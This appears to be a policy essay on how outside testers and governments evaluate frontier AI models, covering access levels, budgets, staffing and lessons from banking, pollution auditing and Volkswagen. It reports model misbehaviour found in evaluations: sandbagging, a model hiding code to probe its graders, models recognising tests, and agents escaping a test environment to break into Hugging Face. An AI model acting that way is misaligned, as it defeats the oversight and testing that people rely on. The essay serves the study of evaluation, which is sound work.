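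White-box testers can, for example, change a model's internal activity while it runs. Such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting misses. Researchers have tried them on open models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had used them on a closed one.

Deeper access to a model isn't always more useful. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning, which requires only grey-box access, revealed hidden abilities that investigators had mostly missed when they studied the models' internal activity.

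Outsiders can learn things from documents and interviews that they cannot learn from the model itself. Even a long study of the weights might not have shown that Google's penalty had reached the model's reasoning, but an engineer who knew about it could have explained it in a minute.

### What outside evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that even this depends on the developer's discretion. The public may not learn who did the testing, either. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors.

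Outside evaluators also often have little time. In 2025 UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues explain that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that failed. They are therefore more likely to miss an ability the model has.

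In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR considerably more than basic access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received a setup guide, the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's full reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

Even so, METR could not produce a standalone estimate of how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to extract information about the tests that would grade it. Better access can help a tester find such cases, but the tester still has to decide how to count them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's account before publication.

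For a September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, half the figure in the EU code. It used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and called the evaluation preliminary. METR did not try to verify that the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and did not assess the model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what people intend). METR wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

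METR gained deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would be most useful.

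### Ways to get the information

Some developers have agreed to provide more access. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with privileges like those of employees. They add that tensions over publication already threaten the evaluators' independence. Government testers also depend on agreements, including the 30-day access arrangement in Executive Order 14409. Agreements can start quickly and adapt to each model, but a developer can decline them or insist on narrow terms.

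The EU AI Office can legally demand documents and access to a model. When the risk and the testing method require it, developers that have signed the code of practice must give evaluation teams the training data, past test results and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). For monitoring after release, they must also give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to those versions' reasoning.

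The code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice depends on what developers generally accept, so the standard may stay low if they all provide little access. Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice may not satisfy the code. They would accept black-box access for minor updates or low-risk models, provided evaluators had 20 business days. They suggest grey-box access for models with a significant jump in ability.

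A legal right to information also needs a way to settle disputes about what it covers. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down their questions, methods and required evidence before testing begins. A developer could object but would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make the final decision. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets online platforms propose alternatives when researchers request data.

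Under the same proposal, evaluators could also find the evidence insufficient. Developers would then have less incentive to withhold information, provided the law didn't let them treat such a finding as a pass.

The duty to provide information has to fall on whoever has that information. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general requested data, the agency failed to provide credible and complete records on time. A hospital or bank that buys access to a frontier model could be in the same position, unable to supply records that only the developer has.

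Officials can also demand only the information they know to ask for. Few would have thought to ask whether a penalty had accidentally reached a model's reasoning. If Google had not disclosed that this had happened, officials might have been able to learn of it only from a member of staff. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections are less help to an engineer who knows that a test is misleading but cannot identify a rule it breaks.

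### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct its weights. A criminal could use a helpful-only version, or a list of tricks that defeat the safeguards. Evaluators who work with several developers might accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

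Many of these risks depend on how the developer provides access. Testers can run fine-tuning and some internal measurements remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For more sensitive work, they can pass background checks and read documents in a secure room at the developer's offices. Their accounts can expire automatically, and the system can record every file they open. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers could safely provide grey-box access now.

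Some of the more ambitious tools, such as secure enclaves, are less practical. Enclaves let outsiders analyse a model in a protected computing environment without seeing its confidential details, but they still require all parties to be online at the same time. Even the simpler safeguards take staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

These measures protect files better than ideas, because an evaluator cannot forget a training method after reading about it. Confidentiality agreements help, and Kalkar and colleagues propose withdrawing official status from evaluators who mishandle secrets. But a developer could still reasonably refuse to show its data-selection methods to someone who will visit a rival the following week.

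Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, since developers already often volunteer for outside assessments. This is weaker evidence, because a company that benefits from a week of black-box testing would not necessarily benefit from opening its training data.

Trade secrecy is a better reason to redact a public report than to redact the regulator's copy. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full findings to the developer and the body that oversees evaluators, and to a regulator or court when the developer needs to correct something. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. Under this system, Anthropic could have kept its research methods from competitors while officials checked METR's interpretation of them. The government would need strong security, since an office holding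 several developers' secrets would be an obvious target for spies.

### Open weights and models that recognise tests

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can inspect and fine-tune the model without permission or a time limit. But the training data, earlier versions and usage logs usually remain private. If Google had published the weights from its accidental experiment, outsiders could have measured how much cheating the model's reasoning left out, but they would have had no earlier version for comparison. Publication also comes too late for outsiders' tests to affect the decision to release the model.

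Even complete access may not be enough to evaluate a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts this problem with COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts no better than untrained volunteers, and its method is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if it were disclosed. Rost argues that transparency is no longer the right remedy because access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem with recent frontier models.

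Rost's conclusion goes too far. Apollo was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might be partly due to its awareness of being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that complete records of the developer's own tests could help distinguish this awareness from honesty. Usage logs might also help, because they show how the model behaves when doing real work. Testers can also use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities, as opposed to hidden tendencies.

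A developer's staff can also mistake good behaviour in a test for good behaviour in general, even after reading every log, so this problem is not a reason to leave the testing to them. Sometimes the relevant measurement does not exist yet. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody noticed this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it had not been created. An official with full access to Google's files might have found no result.

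## Staff, pay and computing budgets in government and industry

A government agency that gains access to a model and its records still needs people who can test the model and interpret the records. Most of those people work for a few companies, which can pay them several times what a government does.

### Skills for writing a test and for running one

Writing the hacking test described earlier takes several kinds of expertise. A security specialist has to design a network whose weaknesses resemble real ones. An engineer who has built AI agents has to write the scaffold, and someone who has trained large models has to fine-tune the model. A test for biological weapons needs a biologist instead of the security specialist.

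The testers also need a statistician, because a threshold of two successes in 20 attempts leaves too much to chance. A model with an 8% chance of success per attempt would reach it about half the time. If the testers made 100 independent attempts and set the threshold at 14 successes, that model would reach it only about 3% of the time, while a model with a 20% chance per attempt would still reach it about 95% of the time.

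Choosing or building a test takes knowledge of the model, the testing method and the danger being tested for. Once the test exists as a software package, a competent engineer can run it on the next model. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, describes this stage as mostly engineering, such as formatting the data and connecting the test to the model.

Running a test well still takes patience and skill in elicitation. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that testers have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to interpret its results.

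Governments already employ biologists, weapons specialists and statisticians, but few people outside the leading developers have trained a frontier model. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that a credible government tester must hire people who have worked at those companies.

UK AISI needed harder hacking tasks within a few years of its founding, which suggests that the need for test-writers won't fall over time. IFP expects it to fall, because a finished test can run for many years before it needs major changes. But an agency that let its test-writers go after the first round would soon be running tests that every new model passes.

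### Budgets and staff numbers

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, because a federal technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years.

ABC News reports that UK AISI's annual budget is about eight times CAISI's allocation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. The two funding ratios are roughly compatible if Transformer counted the loan.

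UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but AISI itself lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. If Transformer's ratio is right, CAISI has a few dozen people at most. The New York Times also mentions £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing for UK AISI. If ABC News is right, that sum would cover about six years at the current rate, so it can't be an annual figure.

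American politicians and analysts have proposed very different budgets for CAISSI. IFP estimated the cost of a limited version that would run basic tests of the main risks, and of a fully equipped version that could do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors H.R. 9363, a bill to establish the centre in law, and co-wrote a broader draft called the Great American AI Act.

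| Annual budget | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISSI's 2026 appropriation |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited CAISSI |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 |
| About $80 million | UK AISI's budget, going by the ABC News ratio |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISSI |
| About $100 million | The sum implied by the Great American AI Act draft, according to Khan |

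IFP assumes each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, CAISSI's appropriation would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. The $84 million budget works out at a little under 200 people.

Stein and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar estimate, that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of people for AI audits. They compared nine systems of inspection, nearly all of them American, including those for aircraft, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the inspecting themselves where the dangers were serious and a few firms dominated the industry. To get their estimate, they scaled those bodies' staff numbers to the size of the AI industry.

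They call this a rough first estimate and acknowledge that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how much testing it needs. Their revenue figure of $25 billion dates from 2024. Updating it would raise the estimate considerably, although the number of companies to inspect has hardly changed.

Estimating staff numbers from the amount of testing required may be more reliable. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a single threat may take up to a dozen people, and Khan puts the number of frontier developers in the US at about five. If all five released a model at once and each model needed tests for hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, the government would need up to 180 testers. It would need fewer if the releases were spread out, but more if it also tested for loss of control. A plausible upper range is therefore hundreds of staff, and a few dozen would almost certainly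 be too few to test every release thoroughly.

### Pay, and what UK AISI achieved without matching it

The top of the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200 in Washington in 2025, according to IFP. Developers sometimes offer AI researchers pay packages worth several million dollars. Five packages of $2 million each would use up CAISI's entire appropriation.

The gap between government and industry pay is much smaller for other inspectors. Stein and colleagues give the market salary of a cybersecurity analyst in the nuclear industry as $122,000, which the government can afford to match. The comparison with nuclear safety is therefore a useful guide to how many inspectors AI might need, but it understates how hard they would be to hire.

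Even so, UK AISI has recruited well with much the same pay limit. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). According to The New York Times, many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some call a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

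The institute has also hired senior people from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The New York Times reports that its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

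UK AISI shows that a government can hire about 100 capable people without paying industry salaries. A government may not be able to hire several hundred this way, because the most public-spirited candidates may be the first to apply. The institute's ties to the prime minister probably helped recruitment too, because recruits could expect people in power to read their results. Rishi Sunak created the institute as prime minister after meeting the heads of three leading developers, and Leung also advises the prime minister on AI.

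### CAISSI's leadership in 2026

CAISI has been much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall before Burns had finished onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, later asked the Commerce Secretary to explain Burns's departure. Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted Burns four days into the job, and wrote that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. A Commerce Department official had thanked Burns and said only that the department had changed its plans.

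Fall resigned in July after three months, the department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). A department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST director Arvind Raman then took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In early November ABC News reported that CAISSI still had no permanent leader and had lost other staff, though it did not say how many.

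UK AISI also has an interim director, so a temporary head need not seriously weaken a testing team. But much of the skill in elicitation comes from experience with particular models, and in a team of a few dozen, few people can replace a colleague who leaves. Burns's removal may also discourage the applicants CAISI most needs. A researcher from a leading developer would have to accept a large pay cut and the risk of losing the job within a week over a previous employer's politics.

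### Is computing the real limit?

At a panel in September 2026, the law scholar Kevin Frazier warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to tokens and chips can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. His example, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report on the incident. They worked unpaid and without all the relevant files, using $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI itself.

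Few nonprofits could easily spend $400,000 on one investigation. That sum is trivial for a national government, although it would be 4% of CAISSI's appropriation. Khan argues that computing is not the main constraint on a government tester with $100 million a year, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Expert staff and secure computers for classified work cost more. IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISSI includes just under $6 million for computing, about 7% of the total.

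Current hacking tests support Khan's view. UK AISI's average cost was about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, 100 tasks with 20 attempts each would cost about $20,000, which is less than a month's spending on one expert at IFP's rate.

Computing costs could grow quickly, though. UK AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If 50 million tokens cost $10, one attempt at a week-long task that uses five billion tokens costs $1,000, and 20 attempts at each of 50 such tasks cost $1 million. Testing one model for one danger would then use about a sixth of IFP's computing budget. Fine-tuning a large model can add millions of dollars more.

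Frazier's warning therefore applies mainly to academics and nonprofits today, but it may later apply to an agency with CAISSI's present budget. A legislature can solve a shortage of computing by spending more, but a shortage of experienced people is harder to solve, and extra tokens are of limited use to a team that cannot tell why a model failed.

Government evaluators also need classified computing, because a test of whether a model can help design a weapon may contain information that the government cannot put on a developer's servers. Khan points out that CAISSI's staff would need security clearances, and that the intelligence and weapons agencies would need a way to send them classified data. She thinks these arrangements could be harder than gathering the intelligence.

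### Ways to hire and keep experts

OpenAI has proposed giving CAISI hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the programme that subsidises semiconductor factories in the US. These would let it hire technical staff faster than the usual federal process allows. OpenAI says they would also allow competitive pay, but Khan argues that they would only speed up hiring. Faster hiring probably won't persuade an engineer who would turn down a salary of $195,000.

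IFP notes that NIST can already pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the ordinary limit by using special federal job categories. These higher salaries could help CAISSI hire the few people who know how to train and test frontier models, without raising everyone's pay. They would not match industry packages worth millions, so CAISSI would still depend on people who want to do public work.

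FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a national laboratory for the Commerce Department. Contractors run most existing US national laboratories and employ their staff outside the federal pay scale. A new laboratory on the same model could pay more than the federal scale allows, but it would take time to set up.

People who join government for a temporary tour of duty give up less than those who join permanently. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the government needed an organisation that could recruit talented people for such tours, and that this would take resources. Someone who arrives straight from a developer also brings knowledge of current models, which a permanent official would gradually lose. But when temporary staff leave, the agency loses what they learned there, so it also needs permanent staff who can keep their tests working.

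Secondments work best for expertise that the government already has. The Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security could lend specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but other agencies have few people who have trained a frontier model. IFP considers secondments a stopgap that would not be enough for even the limited version of CAISSI. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements as well as federal jobs.

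The other remedies depend on dedicated funding, because an agency can't offer secure jobs or build classified computing without a dependable budget. Obernolte told the July hearing that CAISSI would probably need close to $100 million a year. He had offered an amendment to raise the sum in H.R. 9363 from $20 million to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

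The administration could act sooner by moving money within NIST. According to IFP, about 70% of the $1.1 billion account that funds NIST's laboratories is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that flexible money and leave less for other laboratories. IFP also supports a NIST foundation that could accept money from industry and philanthropists, for example to fund fellowships. Unless the foundation's rules excluded frontier developers, those companies could end up paying to train the people who test their models.

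### The revolving door

Hiring from developers creates a conflict of interest, because a tester may go easy on a former or prospective employer. Khan regards this movement between industry and government as almost unavoidable, and criticises OpenAI for proposing tours of duty without specific safeguards such as recusal rules, conflict-of-interest firewalls and cooling-off periods.

Recusal would keep someone who recently left Anthropic from judging a test of Claude. A firewall would also keep that person from seeing the results and rivals' confidential files. A cooling-off period would make departing officials wait before joining a company whose models they had tested. None of these measures removes a financial stake in a former employer, so officials may also have to sell their shares. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI and was an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. Anthropic's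 value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

Conflict-of-interest rules can worsen the shortage of staff. If CAISI had four people who knew how to fine-tune a frontier model and two came from the same developer, recusal would halve its capacity whenever that developer released a model. A larger team could absorb the loss more easily. A one-year ban on all AI work would cost a departing researcher a year of industry pay, and would probably deter many people from taking a temporary government post. A ban limited to the companies whose models the researcher had judged would address the main conflict while still allowing them to work elsewhere in AI.

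Little direct evidence exists on how often AI testers move to companies they have tested. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that government service mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. But these officials oversaw their own agencies' use of AI and did not decide whether a company's model was dangerous. A person returning to a career in industry may also have as much reason to please a future employer as someone entering industry for the first time.

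## What goes wrong when developers choose their own test methods

Developers know more about their models than governments do and have more people and money for testing, but they also have a stake in the result. If a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer may have to delay a release or pay for extra safeguards, so it has a reason to prefer a less demanding test than the public would want. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that build and sell AI also design and promote its evaluations. The same evaluation can serve as marketing, a tool of governance, and evidence for or against regulation.

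### The economics of delegation

According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the economist Bengt Holmström introduced the classic model of this problem in 1977. In the model, a principal leaves a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something different. The principal can't pay the agent for a good decision but can restrict the options. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) applies the idea to the regulation of a monopolist with private information.

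In AI testing, the government is the principal, the developer is the agent, and the decision is how much effort to put into elicitation. Suppose the right effort for a given model lies between 0, the lightest testing any model could need, and 1, the heaviest. Too little effort leaves dangerous abilities hidden, while too much wastes money and delays a useful product. Officials consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The developer knows the right value but prefers to do 0.2 less. The public's loss is the square of the gap between the right effort and the actual effort, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes Holmström's model in the same terms, except that the agent wants too much rather than too little.

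If officials fix the effort at 0.5 for every model, they will test some models too lightly and others too heavily. Writing x for the right effort, the average loss is:

∫₀¹ (x − 0.5)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

If the developer chooses freely, it tests every model too lightly by 0.2, and the loss is 0.2² = 0.040. The public still does better under free choice because the developer adapts its testing effort to each model.

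Officials can do better still by setting a floor of 0.2 and letting the developer choose any effort at or above it. When the right effort is more than 0.4, the developer still does 0.2 too little, and the loss is 0.040. When it is less than 0.4, the floor keeps the developer at 0.2, which is the average right effort for those models, and the average loss is 0.4²/12, or about 0.013. The overall average loss is 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.029.

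If the developer prefers to do 0.35 less than the right effort, free choice becomes the worst arrangement. A floor is still the best, but officials have to raise it to 0.35.

| Arrangement | Average loss, bias of 0.2 | Average loss, bias of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials fix the effort at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Officials decide after asking the developer's advice | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| The developer chooses freely | 0.040 | 0.123 |
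| The developer chooses above the best floor | 0.029 | 0.065 |

The best floor in this example always equals the developer's bias. At a bias of 0.5 or more, officials should simply fix the effort at 0.5. Free choice beats the fixed rule only when the bias is below about 0.29.

Asking for advice works badly because the developer has a reason to understate the effort needed, and officials know it. With a bias of 0.2, officials could learn at most whether the right effort is above or below 0.9. With a bias of 0.35, they could learn nothing. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds more generally that a principal should delegate rather than ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto also usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A developer that expects officials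 to second-guess its proposal has a reason to distort it. Announcing a minimum effort in advance avoids this and leaves the developer free to use what it knows.

Governments can reduce the loss by learning more themselves or by weakening the developer's bias. Suppose officials run enough tests of their own to tell whether the right effort is in the upper or lower half of the range. With a bias of 0.2, the loss under the best floor falls from 0.029 to 0.019. A fixed rule in the middle of the correct half would result in a loss of 0.021, so giving the developer freedom to choose now helps very little. Halving the bias instead would reduce the loss to 0.009. With a bias of 0.35, the two remedies work about equally well, since better knowledge reduces the loss to 0.021 and halving the bias reduces it to 0.023.

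### What the model leaves out

A floor on testing effort works only if officials can see how much effort the developer has made. They can count tokens, attempts and days, but a team can spend its whole token budget on a poor scaffold. The model also treats too much and too little testing as equally harmful. If an undetected ability to make weapons is much worse than a month's delay, the floor should be higher than the calculated value.

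The developer may not know the right effort at the start, either. In Ball and Gao's version, the agent has to work to find out, and freedom to choose gives it a reason to do so. The best rule for a slightly biased agent forbids the options around the one it would pick without investigating. For AI testing, this might mean that a developer could not just use its standard scaffold and a moderate token limit. It would have to show either that the model needs little testing or that it has tested the model heavily. Ball and Gao also find cases where a slightly biased agent is better for the principal than an unbiased one, because penalising it for failing to learn does the principal less harm.

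Governments also deal with the same few developers repeatedly, so each side can build or lose trust. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) study a principal who repeatedly delegates decisions, though to a new agent each time, and still find that a threshold works best when the agent's bias is small.

The biases of 0.2 and 0.35 are invented, and a real developer's bias would be hard to measure, but researchers have measured this kind of bias in other industries where firms assess their own risks.

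### German banks and their own risk models

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. In 2007 Germany adopted international rules, Basel II, that let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Like an AI developer, the bank knew its own business best, and supervisors had to approve each model before the bank could use it.

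*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the gradual introduction of these rules as a natural experiment. Banks moved to the new system one loan portfolio at a time, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year while only one had its capital requirement set by its own estimate. Both were estimating the chance that the company would default, so their estimates should have been about the same.

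Banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital requirements. Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates. For the loans that banks rated safest, the requirement would have more than tripled.

The banks probably knew that these loans were riskier than they reported, because they charged higher interest on them. The underestimates were also largest where banks gained most from them, such as at banks short of capital. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. Part of the gap may have arisen innocently, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will tend to offer it the cheapest loan and win its business. But a bank that believed its own optimistic estimate would have had little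 reason to charge more.

Supervisors had trouble seeing the problem. The underestimates came mainly from new loans. Lowering the estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply would have attracted attention, and banks did not noticeably do so. Supervisors were also checking hundreds of models, one at a time, and could not see the interest rates. An AI regulator that approves a developer's test method could face the same difficulty, since a method that looks reasonable on paper still leaves many small choices to the people who carry it out.

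Some banks estimated only the chance that a borrower would default. Others had more freedom and also estimated how much they would lose in a default, but their reported risks were further from their actual losses. The later Basel III reforms still let banks use their own models, but set minimum values for some estimates and limit how far the models can reduce a bank's total capital requirement. These limits resemble the floor in the delegation example.

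Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks change their behaviour once they know the rules, which makes even a good model less accurate. They also acknowledge that the reform may have had benefits, such as more lending, that they did not weigh against its drawbacks.

The researchers could check the banks' estimates against several years of defaults. An AI regulator usually has no comparable record of outcomes, because a dangerous ability may stay unused until someone causes serious harm with it. But the regulator can rerun the developer's test, which a bank supervisor cannot do with a loan.

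### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much changing incentives can improve the reporting of test results. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

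Under the usual system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the cost of taking all the required measurements. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

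Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of the reported figures were just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one. They had the same skills and equipment in both, so a lack of expertise can't explain the false reports. This is strong evidence that reducing testers' bias can make their reports more honest, including those of paid outside evaluators of AI models, who may face a similar conflict of interest. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together and could not separate their effects. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller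 improvement.

Repeating a measurement is also easier for pollution than for AI. The engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements using the same standard procedures, usually within a couple of weeks. An official who repeats a developer's hacking test needs some of the developer's skill in elicitation, or the second score may be even lower than the first.

### Volkswagen and the fixed public test

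Developers could still game a test written by the government, as Volkswagen did with American emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 vehicles in the US with software designed to cheat emissions tests, and the regulator did not accuse it until September 2015. The company later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The risk of heavy penalties had not deterred it, perhaps because it did not expect anyone to find the software.

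The emissions test's conditions were standardised and public. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that this let an independent party test cars openly and fairly, but also let manufacturers adjust a car's behaviour to the test. A published test for AI models has the same weakness. A developer could train a model to fail or refuse the published hacking tasks while leaving it able to break into other networks. This could also happen by accident if examples from the test ended up in the data used to train refusals.

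Volkswagen's case shows the risk of replacing developers' methods with one fixed public test. A week after accusing Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks, but it did not let manufacturers design the test.

### Gaps in developers' published results

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, that includes the results of safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, describes several weaknesses in these reports, including selective testing or disclosure. For example, a developer may report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around them.

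The choice of test method can change results greatly. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, and scored much higher after retraining. OpenAI published both scores. If it had published only the first, its report would have been accurate but badly misleading.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also notes that reports often don't make clear the limits of the tests or how uncertain the results are. It draws on earlier checklists, under which developers should state their prompting techniques and computing budgets, give scores for comparison, and commit to their analysis before seeing the results.

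The hacking test shows why an early commitment matters. A model with an 8% chance of success per attempt has about a 52% chance of staying below the threshold of two successes in 20 attempts. If the team reruns the whole test whenever the model reaches the threshold, in case something went wrong, and reports the second result, the chance of a reassuring report rises to about 77%. If the team allows itself up to five tests, the chance is about 97%. The team might sincerely believe it was checking for errors, even though it rechecked only the results it didn't like.

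Direct evidence of weak elicitation is patchier. The clearest case is still Meta's CyberSecEval 2, on which Google's researchers sharply raised some scores in 2024 using basic techniques. Recent comparisons between developers' scaffolds and outsiders' mostly cover coding and mathematics, where developers want high scores, so they are weak evidence of how hard a developer tries when a high score could delay its product.

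More complete reports would help outsiders judge a test, but they would not improve the test itself. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for collecting and scoring published evaluations, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat a high score for complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. A developer could fully document a hacking test that gave the model one attempt and almost no computing time. Readers could then see that the test was weak, but only if they knew what a strong one looked like.

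Developers can also have a good reason for leaving some gaps. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. A developer that found an easy way to make its model help with a chemical weapon would be right to leave the method out of a public report, though it could still give the details to officials.

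### Developers' own reasons to test well

Developers often want to know exactly what their models can do. Customers pay for ability, so a company that fails to bring out its model's programming skill loses sales. The same applies to some dangerous skills. A security company, for example, may buy a model because it is good at finding software flaws. Developers may even gain from exaggerating a danger if doing so makes their model look impressive or encourages rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

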